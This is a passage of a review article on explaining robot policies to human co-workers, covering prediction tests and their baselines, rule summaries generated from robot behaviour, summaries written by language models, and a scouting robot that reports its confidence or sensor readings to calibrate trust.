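# Explaining robot policies to human co-workers: the formats and whether they help people predict what a robot will do

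## What a robot policy is and how understanding of it is measured

A robot's policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps what the robot perceives to the action it takes next. People who work beside a robot rely on their guess at that rule whenever they reach into its workspace or hold out a hand for a part. Researchers in explainable robotics try to improve that guess by giving people information about the policy through words, pictures, demonstrations or movement, and some test whether the information helps.

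A robot's policy assigns an action a to every state s, usually written a = π(s). For an arm that hands parts to a human assembler at a bench, the state is everything the controller uses at one moment: which part comes next in the build, where the assembler's hands are, and whether the tray is empty. The actions are the moves the arm can make, such as fetching a part, holding it out, waiting or putting it back. Under its policy, the arm holds out a bracket if that is the next part and the assembler's hands are free, and it waits if a hand is in its path.

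Many policies derive from a reward function, which assigns points to outcomes and actions, and the policy should maximise the total. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a delivery robot that loses three points for crossing mud and one point for every action. If going round the mud takes two extra actions, the robot goes round, because it loses fewer points that way. If going round takes four, it drives straight through. Someone who had seen only the first trip might well conclude that the robot always avoids mud, and would then predict the second trip wrongly. Formally, the reward is a weighted sum, R = w · φ, where φ records features of each step (mud crossed, battery recharged, action taken) and w holds the weight of each feature. The paper assumes that the person knows everything about the robot's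 world except w, so they can learn the policy by learning the weights and then planning with them.

An engineer can write the arm's policy by hand, as conditions and responses or as a plan with named steps, and the program then contains the material for an accurate explanation. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) separates deliberative controllers, which keep a symbolic model of the world and use it to plan ahead, from reactive ones, which respond to each stimulus with one action and need no such model. Hybrid controllers combine the two. A deliberative controller can log its goals and beliefs, and an explanation can quote the log. Engineers can also write reactive controllers by hand, but the paper names reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward by trial and error, as the leading way to produce them. The learned rule is then spread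 across the weights of a neural network. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) points out that inspecting such a policy shows which action the system has learned for which state, but the only reason available for the action is that it should maximise total reward. Vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, are even harder to explain.

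The co-worker normally sees none of this and relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the robot decides, which starts to form before the robot explains anything. For *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a photograph of one of three household robots in November 2023 and asked what explanation they would expect for chores it had done. For the most machine-like robot, 64% of the explanations cited thinking, wanting or perceiving, compared with 74% for the most human-like. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.18), and the high rate for even the most machine-like robot is arguably more interesting. The survey collected expectations rather than predictions, so it leaves open whether a human face makes people predict a robot worse. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*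 (2026) argues that owners of a robot vacuum get by on preconceptions, but that intuition may be too poor a guide in unfamiliar or high-stakes work, where people need explicit teaching.

### What people ask robots

Sakai and Nagai imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how the drink will be cold (it will add ice) or why it chose the pantry (a brother drank the cold one that morning). Much of the research on explanation has concentrated on why-questions, although people seem to ask them less often than that emphasis would suggest.

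For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people online, who watched short videos of household robots or read lists of what a robot had done in their absence. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. The most common category was details of what the robot had done (21.4%), followed by its abilities (12.6%) and its assessment of its own work (10.7%). Why-questions made up 9.8%, and questions about future actions 4.3%.

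The participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question, from 1 to 5. The ranking by importance differed from the ranking by frequency. Questions about potential problems made up only 6.1% of the total but had the highest average rating, 4.01, while why-questions came second from bottom at 3.58. A typical question about potential problems was what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. This is a question about the policy, because the answer is the robot's action in a state the person has not yet seen. The small share of questions about future actions therefore understates people's interest in prediction.

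Execution details made up 23.3% of novices' questions, compared with 15.7% for people with more robot experience, who asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. The format of the prompt had an even larger effect, with execution details making up 36% of questions after a text report and 16% after a video. All of these questions came from spectators of home robots, mostly people encountering each robot for the first time. An assembler in their third month of working beside the same arm might ask quite different questions, but this dataset can't be used to check that.

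Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model attached to a robot can answer any of these questions fluently, but may make the answer up if it has no access to the robot's logs. Such an answer is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the action.

### The explanation formats

An explanation format is the form in which a person receives information about a policy. Formats differ most in how much of the policy they cover. A robot opening a bottle can list "grasp, push, twist", which explains how it did one task once. A policy summary briefly describes the whole policy, in words or chosen examples, so it should also cover situations that have not come up.

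| Explanation format | What it shows | One action or whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary in words | The conditions under which the robot takes each action | Whole policy |
| Selected demonstrations | The robot's behaviour in a few informative situations | Whole policy |
| Symbolic explanation | Named steps or conditions | One action or task |
| Saliency map | The parts of the input that most affected an action | One action |
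| Causal explanation | The factor that produced an action, and what would have happened without it | Usually one action |
| Confidence or performance figure | How sure the robot's estimate is, or how often it succeeds | One decision, or an average over many |
| Joint plan | Who does what, and in which order | One task |
| Failure report | What went wrong, and sometimes the cause | One failed action |
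| Movement signal | The next movement or its goal, through lights, gaze, a projected path or the motion itself | One action |

The distinction between one action and the whole policy is less sharp in practice than in the table. A person who hears the reason for one action will usually generalise from it, so a good test has to measure whether they generalise correctly.

### Prediction tests and their baselines

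In a prediction test, people say what the robot will do, and researchers score the answers against what it does. The wider literature on explainable AI calls the property being tested simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as the degree to which a person with an explanation can correctly predict a system's output. One common version of the test is forward simulation, in which the person sees a situation and predicts the robot's action. The other is counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees what the robot did in one situation, with an explanation, and predicts what it would do if the situation changed. For example, a person might be told that the assembly arm waited because a hand was in its path, then asked what it would do if the hand were gone but the tray were empty. Some recent researchers have a language model take the test instead, which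 costs less than testing people, but the model can bypass the explanation altogether, according to the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

A raw score from either version means little by itself. Suppose an assembler reads an explanation of the arm's policy, then watches 20 recorded moments and says for each whether the arm will hold out a part or wait. The assembler gets 14 right. Flipping a coin would get 10 right on average, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. But if the arm holds out a part in 13 of the 20 moments, someone who had never seen it could score 13 by answering "it will hold out the part" every time. The assembler, having read the explanation, got only one more right than that, out of a possible seven.

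The total also doesn't show which actions the assembler failed to predict. Those 14 correct answers might consist of 12 of the 13 handovers and only 2 of the 7 waits. This assembler can predict when the arm will hand over a part but rarely when it will wait, which is what matters if a hand is in the way. A test with 10 handovers and 10 waits would remove the advantage of always naming the more common action. Even then, the fair comparison is with people who saw the same examples without the explanation. If they also score 14, the assembler's score can be attributed to the examples rather than the explanation.

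Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out most of these precautions. They kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, tested people first without explanations, and made everyone answer every item. They also balanced the items by whether the system had been right or wrong, so that people could not predict its answers well just by working out the correct ones. The same problem arises with robots, because if the arm mostly does the sensible thing, a person who predicts that will score well while knowing nothing about the policy.

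With these controls in place, explanations helped little. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation in person on 32 undergraduates, who had to predict the outputs of two classifiers. One classified film reviews, and the other classified incomes from tables of personal data. LIME, which approximates the system near one input with a simple weighted list of features, raised the students' accuracy on the tables by 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points. None of the other gains was statistically reliable. The study made twenty overlapping comparisons, of which about one would be expected to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so even these two gains deserve some caution. The study also used classifiers, which give one output per input, whereas a robot acts in sequence and each action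 changes what it faces next.

Whether people can see the explanation during the test matters as much as the baseline. If the explanation is in view and concerns the item being tested, it can reveal the answer, as a LIME display does by including the system's predicted output. If it is in view but concerns a different case, the test measures whether people can reason from it. If the researchers remove it first, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, the score depends on what people have added to their mental model of the system. The appropriate test depends on whether workers will have the explanation in front of them on the job. A projected path will still be visible on the factory floor, so it is reasonable to test people with it in view, but workers have to remember a ten-minute briefing hours later, so that calls for a test from memory.

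### Regret, time and correction

Prediction accuracy treats all errors alike. Regret measures how much reward a predicted course of action loses compared with the robot's best one:

regret = R(best course) − R(predicted course)

Suppose the delivery robot's direct route takes five actions and crosses mud, for a total reward of −8. One person predicts a detour of four extra actions, worth −9, for a regret of 1. Another predicts a detour of twelve extra actions, worth −17, for a regret of 9. Both predictions are wrong, but the first person has the penalty for mud nearly right. Lee and colleagues score their participants' answers this way. The measure requires a known reward function, which a network trained to copy human demonstrations may not have.

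Response time is how long a person takes to make the prediction. A correct answer after four seconds is useless if the arm moves after two. Response time has to be interpreted together with accuracy, since people can become faster by being careless. To measure quality of correction, researchers have the person change an instruction, a setting or the position of an object, then check whether the robot succeeds. This is separate from prediction because an assembler may know that the gripper is about to drop the bracket without knowing what to change.

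Task time shows whether an explanation saved the team more time than it took. *Understandable Robots* (2022) proposes dividing it into the share of time the human stands idle, the share the robot stands idle and the share in which both are active. Explanations can improve other measures without shortening the task. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review, found evidence that they make a failed interaction less likely but mixed results on efficiency. It suggests one possible reason, which is that the time needed to show and digest the information cancels the gain.

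### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

The easiest method is to ask people for their opinions. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated 14 items on trust and seven on explanation quality after each run, all on five-point scales. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 people observed a mobile robot that explained its navigation, and two thirds agreed that the explanations increased their trust in it. Such answers are evidence about whether people will accept a robot, but they are easily mistaken for evidence about whether people understand it. Terminology can add to the confusion. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* notes that one robot study used "accuracy" to mean people's own rating of how well they could predict the next move.

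Hase and Bansal found that participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The most direct evidence for a physical robot comes from a hospital ward, where Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks. A robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones about events such as a fall or a closed door. At intervals, the staff answered questions such as what the robot would do after a closed-door alarm, and rated how well they understood each topic. Every question had five options, so guessing would score 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

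A hands-on tutorial improved understanding of the topics it covered. Among the 19 people who answered both before and after it, tested understanding rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and self-rated understanding from 0.14 to 0.53. On topics the tutorial left out, tested understanding rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which is within the noise, but self-rated understanding rose from 0.16 to 0.41. People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt they understood more, even about features they could not have learned about, but they scored lower when tested on those features (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues attribute the lower scores to counterintuitive robot behaviour and the lack of anything to correct people's intuitions.

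The samples were small, and the correlations pool 67 questionnaires from staff, many of whom answered more than once. Some questions were about how the robot's sensing works rather than what the robot would do. But these limitations don't easily explain why one tutorial session made people more confident about things it hadn't covered.

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people side with the robot's decision or delegate a task to it, though *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found these measures less common than questionnaires. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends using both kinds of measure. It also says that trust and reliance should match what the robot can do, and by that standard an explanation is harmful if it raises trust in an unreliable robot arm.

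### Explainability, legibility and predictability

Legibility, explainability and predictability are easily confused. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) adopts a usage in which legibility concerns what the robot is doing, explainability concerns why it is doing it, and predictability concerns what it will do next. Legible motion is designed to let an observer tell the robot's goal early. For example, an arm reaching for the left of two neighbouring bins can swing wide to the left from the start, so that the assembler knows which bin it is heading for well before it arrives. The assembler still can't tell from this motion why the robot needs a part from that bin or what it will do with the part afterwards.

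Angelopoulos and colleagues varied explainability, legibility and predictability separately in an online experiment. Each of the 322 participants saw one of eight sets of images of a robot on its way to a charging station, with each property either low or high. Raising any of the three increased acceptance of the robot and trust in its performance. Raising explainability or legibility also increased moral trust, but predictability had no significant effect on it. Anxiety did not change, and the effect of each property did not depend on the other two.

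Participants also rated how predictable the robot seemed. Having the robot explain itself accounted for more of the variation in these ratings (12%, excluding what the other factors explained) than making it more predictable did (7%). Participants did not have to predict the robot's next move, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations improved their predictions or only made the robot seem more predictable. The same limit applies to any questionnaire that asks only how predictable a robot seems.

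In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper in English, German or Italian, in either a low- or high-transparency version. The high-transparency version raised trust and acceptance, and this time slightly lowered anxiety. The two versions differed in all three properties at once, so the evidence for their separate effects comes only from the first experiment, which used still images.

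## A controller that summarises its own rules in words

Putting a policy into words is the most direct way to correct a co-worker's picture of it. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that lets a robot compose such a description from its own behaviour. They argue that giving people the control code is no substitute, because even co-workers who can read it may get nothing useful from it, particularly if the robot learned its policy statistically. Co-workers may also struggle to find the few behaviours that concern them.

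### From observed behaviour to a sentence

According to *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), an operator specifies which program variables and functions are important, and the system learns a model of the robot from demonstrations. In simple terms, the model records which states occurred and what the robot did in each. It makes little difference whether the robot's policy is a list of hand-written rules or a neural network.

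A raw state is a row of numbers that would mean nothing to most co-workers. The system therefore describes each state as a short list of answers to yes-or-no tests, called predicates, which have English names. For example, "person in zone" might be true whenever a floor scanner registers something within 1.5 metres.

Suppose a co-worker asks when the robot stops. The system sorts the recorded states into those where the robot stopped and those where it didn't. It then runs the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas, to find the shortest combination of predicates that is true of all the stopping states and none of the others. A language template joins the names of those predicates with "and", "or" and "not".

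The system answers three kinds of question. The examples here are for a robot that takes parts off a conveyor belt.

| Question | What the system works out | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do this? | The conditions shared by the states where the robot takes the action | "I stop when a person is in the zone or the part is defective." |
| Why didn't you do this? | The difference between the present state and the states where it takes the action | "I didn't stop because no person was in the zone and the part was not defective." |
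| What do you do when this is true? | The actions recorded in the states that fit the description | "I stop when a person is in the zone." |

### Reducing a truth table by hand

The first answer in the table comes from three predicates: part on belt, part defective and person in zone. These allow eight combinations, but two cannot occur because a part must be on the belt to be defective. A log of the robot at work might show the following for the other six.

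| Row | Part on belt | Part defective | Person in zone | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | runs |
| 2 | no | no | yes | stops |
| 3 | no | yes | no | never occurs |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | never occurs |
| 5 | yes | no | no | runs |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | stops |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | stops |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | stops |

A full answer to "When do you stop?" would have four clauses, one for each stopping row, with three conditions each. The algorithm shortens it by repeatedly looking for two rows that have the same outcome and differ in only one predicate. That predicate makes no difference to the outcome there, so the algorithm drops it. Rows 3 and 4 never occur, so the algorithm can count them as stops wherever that shortens the answer.

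- Rows 2 and 6 differ only in whether a part is on the belt, so they merge into "not defective, person in zone".
- Rows 4 and 8 merge in the same way into "defective, person in zone".
- Those two results differ only in whether the part is defective, so they merge into "person in zone".
- Rows 3, 4, 7 and 8 merge into "part defective".

Together, "person in zone" and "part defective" cover every row where the robot stops and neither row where it runs. Both are needed, because only "person in zone" covers row 2 and only "part defective" covers row 7. This reduces the twelve conditions to two, which the template turns into "I stop when a person is in the zone or the part is defective."

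If the algorithm had counted rows 3 and 4 as running, the shortest answer would have been "I stop when a person is in the zone and the part is not defective, or when a part is on the belt and it is defective," which is just as accurate but much harder to use.

But the same freedom is dangerous when a combination is possible but missing from the log. Suppose nobody had entered the zone while the belt was empty, so the log had no row 2. The algorithm would still produce the same short sentence. If the controller actually ignores people when the belt is empty, the sentence would be wrong when someone might step in to clear a jam, and a reader could not tell from the wording.

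The description also depends on which predicates people supply. If the robot also stops when its motor overheats, but no predicate covers motor temperature, the description cannot include that rule.

### Whether the sentences help people predict

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three types of controller: hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning, which keeps a table of values for states and actions, and deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. They present the descriptions as informative to collaborators and useful to non-experts in diagnosing faults. Later authors describe a comparison with descriptions written by experts. Such a comparison can show that the descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't test prediction, and the 2017 work doesn't establish that reading them helped anyone predict what a robot would do.

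Five years later, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Hayes and Shah's method to teams of robots and tested it on 116 people in an online survey. Participants read an explanation beside a map of a simulated search-and-rescue mission, then predicted what the robots would do. For "why not" questions, they read about one map and made a prediction for another. They answered six questions with explanations from a plain adaptation of the method and six with explanations from an improved version. On average, they got 2.3 out of 6 right with the plain version and 5.2 with the improved one.

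The lower score, from the plain adaptation, is about what people would get by guessing. In the published samples, "when" and "why not" questions offer yes or no, and "what" questions offer five actions plus "I don't know". If all the questions followed this format, someone picking an action or a yes or no at random would average 2.4.

One of its answers shows why. Asked when the aerial robot rescues the victim, the plain version replied that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer leaves out that a ground robot has to help, which the reader needs to know. The algorithm looks for the shortest formula that separates two sets of states, and a coincidence in the log can separate them as well as a real requirement can.

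The improved version filters out irrelevant robots, predicates and actions before it runs the algorithm. The filters rely on knowledge supplied by people, such as that a rescue requires one aerial and one ground robot, so part of the gain comes from what the researchers knew about the task. Filtering also saves a lot of computation, because the worst-case running time roughly triples with each added predicate. For simulated search-and-rescue teams of four and five robots, the unfiltered version failed to answer "when" and "why not" questions within an hour, while the filtered version answered them in less than a tenth of a second.

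The experiment shows that relevant sentences are far better than irrelevant ones. Because every participant had an explanation in view throughout, it can't show how much better relevant sentences are than a map alone, or whether a worker would remember them an hour later.

### Saying "may" when the order is uncertain

The 2022 method assumes that one joint policy controls the whole team. In Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, each robot has its own policy and perceives only its surroundings, so it is often unclear from the logs which of two robots finished its task first. The new method tracks this uncertainty and expresses it as "may" conditions. A typical answer is that robots 2 and 4 must both take part in task C, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.

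Twenty-one people made predictions with these answers and with a baseline that applied Hayes and Shah's approach to each robot separately and merged the results. They predicted significantly better with the new answers on all three kinds of question, and took no longer. The effects were very large (2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations), although each person answered only two questions of each kind per method. The baseline was also weak because it could not represent coordination between robots, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "may".

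In a separate test of policy summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a table of assignments and ordering rules, compared with 3.1 with side-by-side flowcharts of each robot. The researchers told participants their scores before asking for ratings, but they rated the table significantly higher only on completeness.

An explanation that is honest about uncertainty can also tell a co-worker almost nothing. In the largest simulated warehouse, with four robots and 19 tasks, the 2025 method produced "when" explanations with 153 uncertain ("may") conditions and no certain ones.

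*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) had already raised the underlying trade-off for underwater vehicles. Its chat system can give an operator every possible reason for a manoeuvre, each labelled with high, medium or low confidence, or only the reasons it rates as near certain. Informal feedback suggested that hedging words might reduce operators' confidence in the system, but the researchers left a proper evaluation for later. The answers come from a decision tree based on an expert's spoken commentary on mission videos, so they are faithful only as far as the expert understood the vehicle.

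### Summaries written by language models

Templates produce stiff sentences and can combine only the predicates that people have named. A large language model can write freely, and researchers have tried two ways of giving it information about the policy.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train a decision tree to imitate the policy. The route through the tree for an action gives a list of yes-or-no tests, which the language model turns into an explanation. The explanation is most clearly useful when two policies would produce the same move. In their search-and-rescue simulation, an engineer robot heads east past visible rubble, and an observer can't tell from the move alone whether it is exploring or going to clear rubble. If the route contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the robot is exploring and will probably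 leave the rubble alone, whereas tests for rubble suggest that it intends to clear some.

In a user study, participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately when they had the explanations, which they found as helpful for prediction as a human expert's. Of these language-model studies, this one comes closest to the prediction test described earlier, although the agent was simulated and the text explained individual actions rather than the whole policy.

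A human expert checked GPT-4's explanations in batches of 20 and found that some were wrong. For a robot exploring with a distant goal, 90% of the explanations identified the strategy correctly, but only 25% identified the specific goal. When GPT-4 had to predict the next action from the list of tests, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 95%. In the case where it scored 40%, it scored 65% when given no information about the policy. Errors can arise both when the tree approximates the policy and when the text approximates the tree.

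The other approach is to give the language model a log and ask it to summarise the whole policy. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converted 50 episodes of a simulated agent's observations and actions into English and had GPT-4-turbo summarise them. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries, which served as the standard for judging the model's. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed 82% of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half.

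Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented details were minimal. That seems generous, because the summaries lost almost a fifth of the possible score for correctness, though the experts may have rejected some points only because a short video didn't show them. All the experts who judged one summary rejected its statement that the agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles. A worker who believed a similar claim about a real robot might walk beside it too confidently.

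The user study, with 192 participants, compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects video clips of important moments. After watching a longer video of the agent, 75.5% of participants thought the text was better for understanding its behaviour. They then saw a summary in one of the two formats and had to pick out the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, though the text group was significantly more confident on one of them. The preference for text is therefore poor evidence that it helped people understand the agent better.

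The participants' comments help explain the preference. One praised the text for describing "information that isn't visible in the video", and another thought it had revealed the code behind the agent's strategy. But the language model had no access to the code or the network. It worked from a log, which gave it the same kind of evidence the viewers had, so anything it wrote about what was going on inside the agent was a guess.

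People are also bad at noticing when such text is wrong. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants chose between pairs of explanations and could check each one against what the agent did next. They showed no significant preference between explanations with and without invented details. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that laypeople struggled to identify invented facts, and they use the decision tree partly to prevent such errors. Current language models may well produce fewer invented details than the GPT-4 generation did, but people may be no better at catching the ones that remain. A fluent summary with one false condition could be worse for a co-worker than a stiff sentence from a template.

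### Short and detailed explanations

A longer description can cover more of the policy, but the listener has to absorb it while working. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (Nair, Rossi and Rossi) compared short and detailed explanations in an online study. Participants watched four videos of a robot moving or folding cloth. One group saw no explanations, one saw short captions such as "Folding the cloth", and one saw detailed captions such as "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Two more groups saw short or detailed captions only as alerts, for example when the robot's plan changed.

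The researchers measured understanding with the Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST), which two of them introduced with others in a 2023 preprint. They cut each video into clips, which participants put in order. The first and last clips are worth two points each if placed correctly, and the middle clips together are worth two. Questions about the robot's intention and the participant's expectations and confidence are worth another two, for a maximum of eight.

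| Explanations | People after exclusions | Mean score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, as alerts only | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, as alerts only | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that a short explanation is enough. None of the differences was statistically significant. The advantage of short captions over no captions was 0.56 points, about a quarter of the typical spread between individuals. The study recruited 85 people and excluded roughly 30% for failing control questions, including half of the group that saw detailed alerts. The group sizes after exclusions add up to 59, although the paper gives the total as 58.

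The paper also suggests that detailed alerts could help when a robot does something unexpected. In the video where the cloth comes unfolded and the robot hands it to a person, the six people who saw those alerts averaged 7.08, compared with 7.00 for people who saw no explanation.

The measure leaves little room for improvement. People without explanations already scored 6.63, presumably because anyone can work out that a robot picks up a cloth before putting it down. Arranging clips people have already seen is also easier than predicting an action they haven't. And the captions describe single movements, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about how long a policy summary should be.

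The 2022 experiment on robot teams offers some indirect evidence about length. For a three-robot search-and-rescue team, the filtered and plain answers to a "when" question both had four clauses. For a "why not" question, the filtered answer had two clauses and the plain answer had one. Boggess and colleagues attribute the filtered answers' better scores partly to brevity, but given these counts, relevance seems a likelier explanation. None of these experiments properly tested the effect of length by keeping the content of a policy summary fixed and varying only the number of words.

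## A scouting robot that states its confidence or its sensor readings

A sentence such as "I stop when a person is in the zone" helps a co-worker only if the robot can tell whether someone is there. A robot with imperfect sensors sometimes can't, so the co-worker has to decide how much to rely on it. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested whether people made that decision better when a simulated scouting robot stated its confidence or its sensor readings.

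### Acting on probabilities

The robot surveys buildings ahead of a human teammate and declares each one safe or dangerous. Its camera, microphone and chemical sensor give it only indirect evidence of gunmen or toxic chemicals. Engineers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP). The robot assigns a probability, called a belief, to each hidden fact. It updates its beliefs after every sensor reading and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its policy, π(b), maps beliefs to actions because the robot cannot directly observe the true state s.

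Suppose, for illustration, that one building in five contains gunmen. According to the robot's model, the camera misses them 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of buildings without. At a café, the camera detects nobody but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. Out of 1,000 buildings, the robot would expect this combination in 128:

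- 200 buildings contain gunmen. The camera misses them in 60, and the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 48 of those 60.
- 800 buildings contain no gunmen. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80.

The probability of gunmen is 48 out of 128, or 37.5%, so the robot is 62.5% confident that the café is safe. If the talk had been friendly, its confidence would have been above 98%.

Whether 62.5% is enough depends on the robot's reward function. The robot gains points when its teammate stays healthy and has searched every building, and it loses points as time passes. It would declare the café safe if health had a low weight, but dangerous if the weight were high, so that the teammate would put on protective gear.

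Now suppose the camera can't detect gunmen at all, but the robot's model still assumes that it misses only 30% of them. The robot then hears suspicious talk but sees no gunmen in 160 buildings with gunmen and 80 without, so the probability that the café is dangerous is 67%. The robot reports 62.5% confidence that it is safe. That figure is faithful, because the robot used it to decide, but it is wrong. It is still a useful warning, because it is far below the 98% the robot reports when its sensors agree.

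*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes how each part of the model fills in a sentence template.

| Part of the model | What the robot looks up or calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The action it has chosen | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | The probability that its assessment is true | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
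| Observation | The latest sensor reading | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Sensor error rate | How often it expects a sensor to miss something | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Expected outcome | The chance of injury, given its beliefs | There is a 33% chance of injury without protective gear. |
| Reward | Whether the action helps or harms each goal | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

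The error-rate sentence could mislead a teammate, because a robot that hasn't detected that its camera is broken would still report a 30% error rate. The 2016 experiments did not test that sentence or the one about the chance of injury.

### What explanations changed

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the 140 with complete records. Each person worked with one version of the robot on three simulated missions of eight buildings. Before entering a building, they chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

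The researchers built six versions of the robot. Three were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, and 16.7% of their recommendations were wrong. Some versions gave only the decision, some added a confidence figure, and some added readings from all three sensors.

| | Faulty, no explanation | Faulty, confidence | Faulty, readings | Reliable, no explanation | Reliable, confidence | Reliable, readings |
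|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both explanations significantly improved every measure except the share of advice people followed. No difference was statistically significant with the reliable robot, but each group had only 21 to 30 people, so a larger experiment might have confirmed the gap in mission success (77.4% against more than 90%).

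Always following the faulty robot would have produced about 83% correct decisions. People without explanations did worse than that, and people with explanations did better. A correct decision means wearing gear when there is danger and going without when there isn't, so people could be correct by following good advice or ignoring bad advice. The averages therefore imply roughly how well people told the two apart. Without explanations, people ignored 43% of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. With the confidence figure, they ignored 72% of the wrong ones and only 4% of the right ones, and with sensor readings, 66% and 9%. These percentages are approximate, partly because people who died had to search the same buildings again, but they show how decisions could improve so much while the total share of advice followed changed little.

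With explanations, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust rose because the explanations made the robot more useful, although the increase looks like overtrust. People's decisions support this suggestion, since they overruled the robot more selectively when they had an explanation.

One weakness is that only people who received explanations had incomplete records, as Wang and colleagues report for a larger sample that overlaps with this one. Those who received explanations and finished may have been more patient or attentive than people in the groups without explanations.

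### Why a faulty sensor makes the difference

An explanation can improve a decision only if it sometimes gives a person reason to choose differently. When the robot is always right, the best choice is always to follow its advice, so a stated confidence of 78% can only lead people to overrule a correct recommendation. The group that saw such figures followed the reliable robot least, but the difference was not significant.

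With the faulty robot, people have to pick out the one recommendation in six that is wrong. The robot's confidence falls when the microphone contradicts the broken camera, so a person who sees the confidence can ignore any recommendation where it is below, say, 75%. A person who sees the sensor readings can put on gear whenever the microphone picks up unfriendly talk, whatever the robot recommends.

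Both methods depend on the microphone. In the café example, a robot without a microphone would be 93% confident that the building was safe whenever its camera detected nobody, but the building would be safe in only 80% of those cases.

An earlier version of the explanations gave readings from only the chemical sensor and the camera, and a broken camera gives the same reading whether or not there are gunmen. People who worked with the faulty robot and saw these readings trusted it no more than people who received no explanation. They succeeded in 43.0% of missions, compared with 93.7% for people who also saw the microphone reading. Wang and colleagues tested the two versions in separate rounds and shortened the text in the second, so the microphone was not the only difference, but shorter text seems unlikely to account for a gap of 50 percentage points.

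### Relying on a robot and predicting it

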